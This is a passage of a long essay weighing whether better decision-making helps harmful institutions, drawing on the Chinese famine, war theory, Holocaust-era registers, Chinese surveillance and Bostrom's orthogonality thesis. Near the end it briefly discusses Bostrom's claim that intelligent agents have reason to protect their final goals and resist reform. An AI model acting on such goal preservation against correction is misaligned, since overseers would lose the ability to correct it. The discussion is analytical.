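This is positive for the first five years and negative after that. If the skills fade after five years, the training does about 2.2 units of good in total. If they last for 20, it does about 11 units of harm, even though the institution was a good choice at the time. The result is sensitive to how much harm a bad institution could do. If the yearly harm were 1 unit instead of 3, the training would do about 4.4 units of good over 20 years.

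Aims can improve, although the example assumes they never do. Dictatorships fall and harmful companies sometimes reform, and skilled officials may then be very valuable to the new leadership. If aims change often in both directions, an institution's present aims are a poor guide to who will be using its skills in 20 years. Targeted improvement then loses much of its advantage over neutral improvement, at least for skills that last that long.

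Vaintrob recommends changing an institution's aims and improving its decisions together. If a later government then restores the old aims but keeps the better methods, the institution may end up more harmful than it was before the reform.

Temporary help is safer in this respect. Trainers could supply a health ministry with forecasts for one epidemic season and renew the arrangement each year, instead of building a permanent forecasting unit that the interior ministry might take over. But the health ministry would then never learn to manage without them. Legal limits on how an institution may use its skills or records can last longer, but someone outside the institution has to be willing and able to enforce them. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used that power to negotiate conditions for the change.

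## Do harmful decisions come from mistakes or from aims?

Suppose a dam bursts and floods a village. The cause may be error, if engineers misread a crack in the wall. It may be indifference to outsiders, if the owner knew about the crack but left it alone because repairs were expensive and the villagers weren't customers. Or it may be intent, if an army blew up the dam to drown the villagers.

A course in risk assessment might have helped the engineers save the village. It would have made less difference to the decision of the owner, who already knew the risk, and it might have helped the army choose the night when the water was highest. Value-neutral improvement therefore looks good if most harm comes from error, as 80,000 Hours assumes when it guesses that malice is rare. Even Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* attributes many of the world's biggest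 problems mostly to incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate. But better decision-making would not remove indifference, because a well-run institution can still disregard the interests of outsiders.

### The Chinese famine of 1959–61

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in rural China in just over three years, more than in any other famine in history. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) studied 19 provinces that held 77% of the country's population and suffered about 87% of the famine deaths. They found that the countryside as a whole still had enough food after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, with grain worth 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimated that preventing deaths required 804 calories, which seems low, but the average also exceeded the 1,871 they thought necessary for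 heavy labor and healthy children.

Some places must therefore have had far too little while others had plenty. Death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years. Officials were known to exaggerate harvests at the time, so Meng and colleagues also estimated production from the weather, soil, land area and rural population. They then used the 1990 census to see how many people born around the time of the famine had survived in each county. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors.

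They trace the pattern to how the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, often using harvest figures at least two years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. Their example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons. The planners expect a normal harvest four years in five and set fixed transfers that would give everyone the same amount on average.

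| Tons of grain (rounded) | Richer farmland | Poorer farmland | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed transfer | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest is 336 tons, enough to give each place 112 tons. But the quota doesn't change, and people on the best farmland go hungry.

To estimate how many deaths this caused, Meng and colleagues compared each province's actual harvest with the harvest the government would have expected from past figures. Death rates rose where the harvest fell well short. They calculated that the rigid quotas explained 32 to 43% of the famine deaths, depending on whether they adjusted for how zealously a province had pursued the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid industrialization and collective farming. They call this a crude estimate, and it depends on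 their reconstruction of what planners expected.

China's leaders had reasons to want peasants to survive, since the countryside was the Communist Party's base of support. In 1957 Mao had warned officials not to repeat Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain. In 1961 the government finally sent large amounts of grain to the villages and began importing more than it exported. It kept much the same system afterwards, but reduced its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. These facts suggest that the leaders did not want the famine, and that better information about the danger would have saved lives by leading them to take less grain.

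However, the leaders rejected some of the information available to them. Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, warned of possible famine at a meeting in Lushan in July 1959, months before the state collected that year's harvest. Many others at the meeting did not believe him and argued that any shortages would be due to poor enforcement of collective farming. The government had also sent many capable officials away for re-education, which left fewer statisticians to estimate harvests. Local leaders sometimes reported too little grain to keep some for themselves, and sometimes too much to impress their superiors. Meng and colleagues point out that one advantage of a fixed quota was that it gave local leaders less reason to lie.

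A more accurate forecast would probably have saved many lives if Mao and his colleagues had believed it and changed the quotas. But they might have responded to it as they did to Peng's warning. The larger failure was that officials could not safely report bad news. Fixing that would still count as improving decision quality, because it would have helped the leaders get what they wanted. But they also wanted grain for the cities and for export in exchange for industrial equipment. They planned to take everything the villages didn't need for food and seed, so peasants would suffer from any miscalculation. The famine was largely a mistake, but it was so deadly because the leaders were willing to risk peasants' lives.

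### Wars between governments that reason well

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examines how war could happen even if neither side reasoned badly, given that both usually end up worse off than if they had settled beforehand. Suppose state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and its opponent *a* and *b*, measured as shares of the disputed territory. Both sides then prefer peace if A gets a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. With even odds and costs of 20 each, as in the earlier example, A's share could be anything between 30 and 70 out of 100. Two problems can still prevent a deal.

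One cause of war is private information that each side has reason to misrepresent. Suppose A knows that war would cost it 20, but thinks it equally likely that war would cost B 10 or 45. If A demands 60, B will give way in either case, because fighting would be no better. If A demands 95, B will give way only if its costs are 45. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to A. The larger demand therefore brings A 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 30 = 62.5 on average, compared with 60 from the smaller one. A government that calculates correctly will demand 95 and accept an even chance of war. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, since a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the side making it.

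A could ask B how much a war would harm it, but B would claim that the harm would be small whether or not this was true. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg," and such warnings had little effect in Berlin. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have reduced its chances.

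Better reasoning can partly help with this problem. It can't make an opponent's promises or threats honest, but Fearon thought that ordinary limits on reasoning might explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. When an opponent refuses to back down, leaders should consider that it may be stronger than they believed. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis had revised their estimate of their chances of winning in this way. Forecasting courses teach people to make such revisions.

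The other problem is commitment, which can lead to war even when both sides know everything. Suppose a territory will yield 10 a year for ten years, and each side would lose 20 in a war. A declining state has an 80% chance of winning now, so it can expect 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 from fighting, while its rival can expect 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0. Both would do better by dividing the yield 65 to 35. But in a year the odds will have reversed. The declining state could then expect 0.2 × 90 − 20 = −2 from a war, so its rival could break the deal and demand the rest of the yield. The declining state can count on only the first year's 10 if it keeps the peace, compared with an expected 60 if it fights now, so it attacks.

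Better forecasts might make this kind of war more likely, because a declining state that had not noticed the change coming would have no reason to attack. The two states need a way to make the rising one keep its word, such as an outside power that can enforce the agreement. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly promise that it would still show restraint in the Balkans ten years later. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, extends the argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI.

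Fearon's model treats each state as a single person who bears all the losses from fighting. He deliberately leaves out wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer, although he considers them very important in practice. Suppose each ruler in the original example personally bore only 1 of the 20 that their country would lose in a war. Each would then expect 49 from fighting, so both would accept peace only if each received between 49 and 51. Even a small disagreement about the odds could start a war. More accurate estimates would help, but the rulers would still be risking mainly other people's lives.

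### Indifference on factory farms

Factory farming, which Vaintrob used as an example of a very harmful activity, depends less on miscalculation. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the causes of mass atrocities, factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year. The companies want to produce cheap meat and eggs, and they can do this very competently. They know the animals live in crowded conditions, but the animals' suffering matters to them only when it affects costs, sales or the law.

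Better management helps a company's animals only when their interests happen to coincide with the company's. Suppose adding 1,000 hens to a barn would earn a company an extra 2,000, but the crowding would spread disease and cost it 2,500. A company that overlooked the disease would add the hens and lose money. A careful one would not add them, which would be better for the birds too. Now suppose a new vaccine reduces the cost of disease to 500. The careful company would add the hens and make 1,500, while one that still relied on the old figures would leave the barn less crowded.

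One way to separate error from indifference is to ask what decision-makers would do if they saw all the consequences. The engineers in the dam example would repair the crack. The managers of a farming company would probably carry on after watching a film of their own barns, because they already know what is in them. Customers may know much less, and some might pay more for better conditions if they learned how farms treat animals. But most Swiss voters rejected the proposed ban on factory farming. Some may have doubted that the ban would work, so the vote doesn't measure indifference exactly, but it suggests that informing the public would leave much of the harm in place.

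Competition can also keep owners from treating their hens well, even if they would prefer to, because a company that gives its hens more space may lose customers to cheaper rivals. A law that applied to every farm could help these owners, and negotiation tools might help them agree to support one. But the same tools could help owners who don't care about the birds organize against the law.

### Malevolent and fanatical leaders

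Malevolent people may be rare in the general population but fairly common among rulers. If 1% of people were malevolent, and they were ten times as likely as others to reach high office, they would hold about 9% of high offices. Althaus and Baumann (2020) think people with malevolent traits may well be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because they often crave power and some of these traits help them get it.

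They define malevolence as strongly elevated levels of at least some of four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy (which includes a lack of empathy and guilt) and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Hitler had a film made of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him and, according to his armaments minister Albert Speer, watched it repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture. Officials serving such a leader might make excellent forecasts and plans, which would make things worse for the leader's victims.

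It is harder to establish whether the leaders' personalities caused the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that power may make people crueler. They also think extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. Still, Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, which suggests that the leader mattered, though both men also governed in calmer times.

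*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them," and a willingness to use any means, including mass violence. It counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It attributes the other two, the First World War and King Leopold's rule of the Congo, mainly to competition between states and to greed.

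Fanatics cause harm through both error and intent. They mean to hurt people, but many sincerely believe they are saving the world, and their reasons include false claims about race, class enemies or the will of God. In principle, better reasoning could therefore stop them. The essay describes a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" who revises his beliefs in response to evidence. But real fanatics treat doubt as betrayal and are unlikely to use a fact-checking tool on their own doctrine. Their followers may be easier to influence, since some join under pressure from others or in the hope of advancement.

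In comments on the essay, a doctoral student in sociology raised the philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's argument that reason can become a tool of domination when people reduce it to calculation and control. A co-author replied that the Nazis had rejected reason as a guide to truth, but agreed that they had used railways and bureaucracy efficiently. Both accept that a regime can be good at carrying out its plans without ever questioning them, so their views have similar implications for the choice between neutral and value-aligned improvement.

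### What a fair count would need

The essay's figures on deliberate killing are much more systematic than anything available for error. It lists 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. But it leaves out accidental famines because it focuses mainly on what deliberate killing reveals about people's aims, so the count can't show whether deliberate harm is greater than accidental harm. In the essay's view, natural and accidental harms are still the larger category today, though this is likely to change as technology gives people more control over the world.

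The total also depends on the starting date and on which victims are counted. The essay leaves out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which it estimates killed more than 15 million people each, because most of those deaths came before 1800. It also leaves out factory farming. Including these would greatly increase the amount of harm counted as done for profit. Counting only deaths also misses people who survive in misery. In North Korea, the essay's example, the regime has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades but keeps most of its 26 million citizens poor and afraid.

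A fair count would start from a broad sample of important decisions, including some that turned out well. If researchers look only at disasters, they can't tell whether a trait such as overconfidence is more common among governments that cause them. They would also need to agree beforehand on how to classify causes and have several people classify each case separately, because people can explain the same event differently. For example, between 500,000 and a million people died in the killings in Indonesia in 1965–66. The sociology student saw the killings as evidence that Western governments could support mass murder in the name of freedom and rational order. The essay's author attributed them largely to fanatical anti-communism and called Western support a failure to live up to liberal principles. Another commenter objected that Marxists excuse communist atrocities in much the same way.

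Researchers cannot always divide the blame between error and indifference into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose people starve only because a government both overestimates the harvest and refuses to release its reserves. Either correcting the estimate or releasing the reserves would have saved everyone, so error and indifference each explain all of the deaths. To judge value-neutral improvement, it is most useful to ask how many people would have lived if the same leaders had received and believed accurate information. The estimate of 32 to 43% for China measures something slightly different, because it compares the actual quotas with ones that adjusted perfectly to each harvest.

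Finally, the count would have to weight each case by the harm it did, because a few very harmful cases can outweigh many others. The ten worst of the 116 episodes account for 68% of the deaths. Suppose 99 well-meaning governments each cause 100,000 deaths by mistake, and one fanatical government deliberately kills 20 million people. Then 99% of these governments mean well, but their mistakes cause only about a third of the deaths.

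## Does capability make harmful states more harmful?

The fear that better decisions make harmful institutions more harmful is hard to test directly, because nobody seems to have trained a repressive government in forecasting and measured the results. But historians and economists have studied governments that already had good records, well-run offices or new surveillance technology when they began persecuting part of their population. They study state capacity, a state's ability to gather information, administer and enforce its decisions.

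State capacity includes the ability to know where citizens live, make officials obey, deliver services such as roads and pensions, and foresee the results of policies. These abilities may have different effects. Most of the evidence is about the first three, while a forecasting course mainly improves the fourth.

### Population registers

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics bureau, reported rapid progress on a register that would follow every resident "from cradle to grave." He expected it to simplify town administration and help social research. Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the authorities find people and deport them to death camps.

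*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten documented cases in which officials used population data for persecution, or tried to collect more of it when such use was likely. One is Rwanda, where Belgian colonial officials used a register in the 1930s to sort people into Hutu and Tutsi. The register was still running in April 1994, when local offices were sending monthly population figures by ethnicity to the capital. The organizers of the genocide used the register to plan killings.

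Data are more dangerous when a state can use them to find people. National and regional totals are useful for propaganda and general planning, but soldiers can't use them to work out which homes to go to. They can do that with names and addresses, and figures for very small areas can be almost as useful. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with their internment. The Bureau has denied releasing individual records, and Seltzer and Anderson found no definitive evidence that it did, but the maps were detailed enough to help the army find people.

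Few of the officials in these cases seem to have been fanatics. Seltzer and Anderson judge that bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal mattered more than ideology, patriotism or fear in the twentieth-century cases studied so far. Lentz and several of the others were highly regarded technicians who wanted better systems and took the chance to build them. This should worry anyone who improves institutions without asking about their aims. But Seltzer and Anderson were looking for abuses, so their cases aren't a representative sample and can't be used to estimate how often a register leads to abuse.

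The surest safeguard is not to record who belongs to a vulnerable group. The Dutch authorities removed religion from their register and census soon after the war. But this makes discrimination harder to measure, and some minority groups in the United States and Britain have campaigned for more detailed data about themselves. Confidentiality laws interfere less with useful statistics, but they are less reliable in a crisis. Congress set aside US census confidentiality in both world wars, and in the second, the Census Bureau's director was willing to ignore the law even before Congress changed it.

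### Why so few Dutch Jews survived

The Dutch register has become the standard example of a useful public record that turned deadly, partly because of how few Jews survived there. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, gives these figures:

| | People the Nazis classed as Jews | Share who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 27% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 60% |
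| France | 320,000 | 75% |

If the Dutch rate had matched the Belgian one, about 46,000 more people would have lived. The comparison is a reasonable starting point because *General Introduction Part II*, from the European Holocaust research network EHRI, describes all three countries as long-standing liberal democracies where Jews were a very small part of the population and no law discriminated against them.

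But the occupations also differed. The historian J. C. H. Blom emphasizes the thoroughness of Dutch officials, the nearly complete register, and identity cards that were hard to forge. He also notes that Hitler gave the Netherlands a civilian administration in which the SS and committed Austrian Nazis were strong, while the army governed Belgium and France and was less willing to help with deportations. The Netherlands had few forests to hide in and no friendly border. Other historians point out that Jews in Belgium went into hiding earlier and in larger proportions, with help from their own resistance organizations. Three countries with at least half a dozen differences between them are too few to calculate what share of the deaths was due to the register.

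Croes and Peter Tammes compared survival rates within the Netherlands by matching wartime lists of 126,619 Jews in 306 municipalities against a memorial book of the dead. The survival rate was 12% in Winschoten, 52% in Enschede and 64% in Tilburg, even though officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere. Croes concludes that registration cannot explain the low national rate.

That conclusion goes too far. A factor shared by every Dutch town can explain why survival differed between the Netherlands and Belgium, even though it can't explain why survival differed between Dutch towns. If the register had lowered survival by 20 percentage points in every town, Winschoten and Enschede would still have been 40 points apart. The variation does show that being on the register did not determine whether a person survived.

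Refugees' death rates are also weaker evidence for the register's importance than they seem. Seltzer and Anderson report that foreign Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that refugees avoided registering. Croes and Tammes found that German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, except in Amsterdam, where German Jews held important posts on the Jewish Council. They also report that hardly anyone refused to register, but their data come from the registration lists, which would omit any refugees who didn't register.

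Croes thinks the police hunt for people in hiding was more to blame. The German security police and their Dutch helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews in the Netherlands, compared with at most about 8,200 in Belgium, although similar numbers had gone into hiding. Towns with more pro-German policemen had lower survival rates. In the province of Utrecht, where 51% survived, a group of Dutch detectives were mostly responsible for catching hidden Jews. They had little supervision and let many go, sometimes for money. Corruption and poor supervision of officials, usually signs of a badly run state, saved lives there.

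### The same offices under new orders

*The Cost of State-Building* (Heldring 2025) compares towns within Germany, which avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. Before unification in 1871, Prussia had given its towns more responsibility than other German states did, and its local governments remained more effective long afterward. Heldring found that, among municipalities within 50 kilometers of Prussia's old border, those that had been Prussian deported 36% more people than the others, after adjusting for the number of Jews counted in the 1939 census.

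The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, ran the deportations, but it relied on town officials. In January 1942 the mayor of Leipzig called a meeting of the police chief, the heads of several city offices and other administrators to prepare for a transport. The city provided a school gymnasium as an assembly point and later made its trams available. When the Gestapo brought a list of people to deport, the officials added names they thought were missing and removed the names of people they believed were dead.

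Heldring tested in several ways whether Prussian towns deported more people only because they were more antisemitic or because the Gestapo made more effort there. Using records of 425 train transports, he compared stops of the same train, which had the same guards, route and orders. Prussian towns still deported people more effectively. He also collected records of 744 antisemitic attacks and other incidents from before the Nazis took power, when party thugs acted without help from local government. These were no more common in Prussian towns.

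The Prussian towns were better at ordinary work too. They collected more tax for their level of economic development, did more to extend unemployment benefits, and provided better services such as road building and trash collection. Their advantage in services was the same before and after 1933. The towns had no experience of mass deportation, but they knew how to keep track of residents and organize transport. Heldring calls this capacity "fungible," meaning officials could apply it to a new purpose because the tasks were similar.

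The optimistic view of bureaucracy, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is that professional officials will resist illegal orders. The German case tests this only partly, because the Nazis took great care to make persecution legal first. The Prussian effect was concentrated in towns where more people had voted for the Nazis, where district administrators had been zealous about deportation before Berlin ordered it, where local government was more hierarchical, and where more officials had earned a tenured rank that partly rewarded commitment to the service. Heldring treats a high Nazi vote as a sign of weak electoral oversight, but the Nazis had abolished elections by then, so the vote may instead measure how many residents were willing to help.

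### Facial recognition in China

Unlike the German officials, who inherited their abilities from earlier governments, Chinese police have been buying theirs. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined nearly three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. A police department in Heilongjiang signed one of these contracts for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

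Chinese police bought more facial recognition software in the three months after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Fast-growing cities might have had both more protests and bigger technology budgets, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest led to the purchases. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may prevent protests in one prefecture while they go ahead in another. Where the storm falls is a matter of luck, so if police in the second prefecture then buy more software, the protest is probably the reason. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

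Finding out whether the software worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually favors unrest had less effect where police already owned more of the software. In a prefecture with an average amount, a one-unit rise in their index of such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture one standard deviation above average, it raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less.

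AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks did not significantly reduce the effect of the weather, so the result does not seem to be explained by cities being modern or well governed in general. Past unrest did not reduce the effect either. But only the weather was random. Prefectures that bought more software may also have recruited more informers or worked harder to intimidate organizers. The estimate is also fairly imprecise, and in two of the four main versions it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

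Surveillance cameras had no clear effect on their own, but combined with facial recognition they roughly halved the effect of the weather. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. This could also make a ruler safer, because a government that needs fewer officers on the street depends less on their willingness to obey.

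The contracts also helped the suppliers. In the two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Both commercial and government products increased. The count covers new products and major upgrades, most of which were probably modest improvements. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's demand for political control may make surveillance tools available to others. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

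All this is evidence that a government can buy technology that reduces protest. It is much weaker evidence that the technology keeps a regime in power, and Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

### Why weak states may abuse people more

Comparisons across many countries often find more harm in weak states than in strong ones. *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* describes how security experts in rich countries, who used to worry about powerful authoritarian states, came to worry more about weak ones. Englehart (2009), in *State Capacity, State Failure and Human Rights*, found that countries with corruption, low tax revenue and little law and order had worse records on their citizens' personal security. Extrajudicial killings depended heavily on state capacity, while political imprisonment depended more on whether the country was a democracy.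 Englehart concluded that overly strong states are the problem in only a limited set of cases, and later argued in a book that even strong authoritarian states tend to treat people better than weak states do.

*Managing to mitigate abuse*, a study of 134 countries from 1984 to 2010, found that people were safer from bodily harm where the bureaucracy was stronger, independently of democracy. *External threats, capacity, and repression* looked at developing countries from 1980 to 2016 and found that foreign threats led governments to repress people more, but also to build stronger states, which reduced repression.

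The usual explanation is the principal-agent problem. A government that can't pay its soldiers may be unable to stop them from robbing villages, and one without working courts can't do much about militias or police officers who kill suspects. Such abuses can happen even if the leaders want to prevent them. A stronger state has more power to stop both its own officials and private killers.

But a ruler may also order abuses, which better control over officials won't prevent. In *Are stronger states more humane?*, Chae (2021) used this distinction to challenge Englehart. In data from 142 countries between 1981 and 2002, state capacity improved human rights in democracies but not necessarily in dictatorships. Chae argues that this is because capacity reduces unauthorized abuse everywhere, but dictatorships authorize much more of the abuse that remains.

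A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose officials left to themselves would commit *U* abuses a year, and would commit *A* if they did exactly what the ruler ordered. If the ruler controls a share *c* of what they do, the total is

*U*(1 − *c*) + *Ac*.

More control over officials reduces total abuse if the ruler orders less than they would commit on their own, and increases it if the ruler orders more. Suppose officials would commit 100 abuses on their own (*U* = 100). Under a fairly restrained ruler who orders 20, raising control from 30% to 80% lowers the total from 76 to 36. Under a murderous ruler who orders 1,000, the same increase in control raises the total from 370 to 820.

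Restrained rulers could easily be more common than murderous ones, in which case stronger states would have better records in most countries and most years. But in this example, the improvement saves 40 people from abuse under a restrained ruler and adds 450 victims under a murderous one, so it would do more harm than good on average if the chance of a murderous ruler were above about 8%.

The cross-national studies are also limited by what they measure. Chae used ordered logistic regression, which predicts which of several ranked grades a country will receive. If the worst grade includes both governments that kill thousands of people and governments that kill millions, this method can't show that a stronger state killed more. Corruption and lawlessness are awkward measures of weakness, because a policeman who robs people at a checkpoint is evidence of both a weak state and an abusive one.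 A civil war can reduce tax revenue and increase killings at the same time, making it look as though low revenue caused the killings.

Capacity might also affect how long a repressive government lasts. If it helps the government survive, total harm can rise even when yearly harm falls. Suppose a dictatorship causes 100 units of harm a year and has a 5% chance of falling each year. On average, it would last 20 years and cause 2,000 units of harm. If better administration reduced the yearly harm to 90 units but also cut the chance of falling to 4%, the dictatorship would last 25 years on average and cause 2,250 units.

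This assumes that harm stops when the dictatorship falls. *Better the Devil You Know?* compared stable autocracies with failed ones and found that people's physical safety was far worse after failure, apparently because the loss of central authority allowed warring factions to develop. A longer-lasting dictatorship may therefore be the lesser evil if people expect a civil war to follow, though probably not if they expect a functioning democracy.

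### From administration to reasoning

The evidence that capability makes harmful states more harmful is strongest for information that identifies individuals. Registers and facial recognition let a state find particular people, and both have helped governments harm them. Well-organized services can be almost as dangerous, as the Prussian towns showed, but only if the government's harmful aims require work similar to what those services already do. Skill at vaccinating children might transfer to organizing deportations, because both require knowing where families live, but skill at building sewers seems less likely to.

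Control over officials has the most mixed record. It protects people from corrupt police, but it also makes police more likely to carry out harmful orders. Jews in the Dutch city of Utrecht were safer because detectives disobeyed. Where unpaid soldiers rob villagers, more obedience would help the villagers if commanders want the robbery to stop.

Few studies have examined foresight in this way. Beraja and colleagues argue that predictions are extremely valuable to an autocrat, who could use them to track individuals, identify likely protesters, and offer people rewards or threaten them. But their data are about facial recognition, which police use mainly to identify people. Predicting how a new tax will affect the harvest is a different skill, and even a brutal government could use it to prevent hunger it didn't want, as more accurate forecasts might have done during the Chinese famine.

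The German evidence applies only partly to reasoning. Heldring found no sign that larger staffs or better-educated officials were central to the difference between Prussian and other towns. Prussian local government was distinctive because it divided its work into more specialized jobs. The result is therefore more about organization than judgment, and it doesn't show what would have happened if the same officials had been trained to think more carefully.

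His explanation of how skills transfer between purposes is more worrying. If abilities transfer between similar tasks, a general skill such as forecasting should transfer especially well, because officials make predictions in almost every job. An analyst who can estimate how many people will go to a clinic next month can probably learn to estimate how many will go to a demonstration.

Abilities can also be more useful in combination, as facial recognition and cameras were in China. So the forecasting course would probably be most dangerous in a state that already has detailed records, obedient officials and powerful police. Trainers could reduce the risk by working with agencies that have no police powers, and by using regional totals or samples instead of individual records. But others may use an agency's knowledge for purposes unrelated to its ordinary duties. In Leipzig, the heads of housing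 and finance knew more than other officials about where the city's Jews lived.

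## Does better reasoning improve aims?

If learning to reason better also improved people's aims, value-neutral and value-aligned improvement would have similar results, and trainers could worry less about whom they taught. A forecasting course for the secret police, for example, would be much less worrying if officers who learned to reason better also lost interest in persecuting people. Philosophers have argued about whether reasoning improves the aims of people and AI systems, and experimenters have tested parts of the idea on volunteers.

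### Intelligence without good goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Vaintrob used as an analogy for institutions, comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is close to decision quality. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

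Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent mind would not necessarily discover moral truths and feel moved to act on them, because it could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty lets people grasp such truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be an excellent planner.

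The thesis is about which combinations of skill and aims are possible, so it is little guide to which are common. A person can be tall and light, but tall people usually weigh more. Similarly, skill and good aims could usually go together in institutions, even if either can exist without the other. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, and institutions are made up of people. Most officials love their children and dislike watching cruelty, which a sand-counting machine need not do. But this is only limited reassurance, since the administrators who organized deportations from Leipzig presumably had ordinary human instincts too.

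An institution may also change its aims because it depends on other people. Bostrom thinks intelligent agents normally have a reason to keep their final goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. He allows exceptions, and two of them fit institutions well. An agent may change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because others care what its goals are. Suppose a clothing company foresees that customers will leave if they learn it uses child labor. It may adopt a stricter policy and hire managers who believe in it, and those managers may keep the policy even after customers lose interest. Voters and courts can put similar pressure on a ministry. However, this kind of foresight makes an institution responsive to whoever can hurt it, so a police force that depends on a dictator will use its foresight to please him.

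Bostrom's general rule that agents have reason to protect their goals is more worrying than the exceptions. If it holds, a harmful institution that learns to reason better may also get better at resisting reform. For example, it might notice early that a new oversight office threatens it and withhold information from the office. This is another reason to change a harmful institution's aims before training its staff.

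Better reasoning is most likely to improve aims that are only steps toward something else, and Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise such aims routinely as they learn. A ministry that builds dams to reduce poverty may stop if it learns that they drive out more farmers than they help. Its aims would then seem to have improved to someone who thought its aim was to build dams. A company that crowds its hens to make money will also reconsider if crowding becomes unprofitable, but it will still aim to make money.

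### Knowing what is good and doing it

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that using drugs, implants or genetic changes to make people smarter would be dangerous unless people also became more moral. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) restates the argument and responds to criticism from the philosopher John Harris. They argue that smarter people would speed up science, which gives small groups access to ever more destructive weapons, and that among billions of people, a few will want to use them. Faster progress is therefore worse in one respect until humanity's morals improve.

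The argument relies on harming people being easier than helping them. Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever have the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card.

Harris rejected this in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 helped overpower a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people aboard, probably saving them all within minutes. He also cited vaccination, which ended smallpox after the disease had killed hundreds of millions. Harris thought that incompetence was at least as likely as malice to cause a catastrophe, and that slowing science would cause deaths every day. He called science, innovation and education "our only proven form of moral enhancement to date."

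Harris uses racism as an example of a moral failing that people can overcome by learning. Persson and Savulescu agree that it helps to learn that racist beliefs are false, but they doubt that this removes hostility toward outsiders. In their view, a good person must also want to do good strongly enough to overcome selfishness and favoritism. Harris had conceded that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, so it is hard to see how knowledge alone could be enough. A dam's owner, for example, may know that a crack endangers someone else's village and still not repair it.

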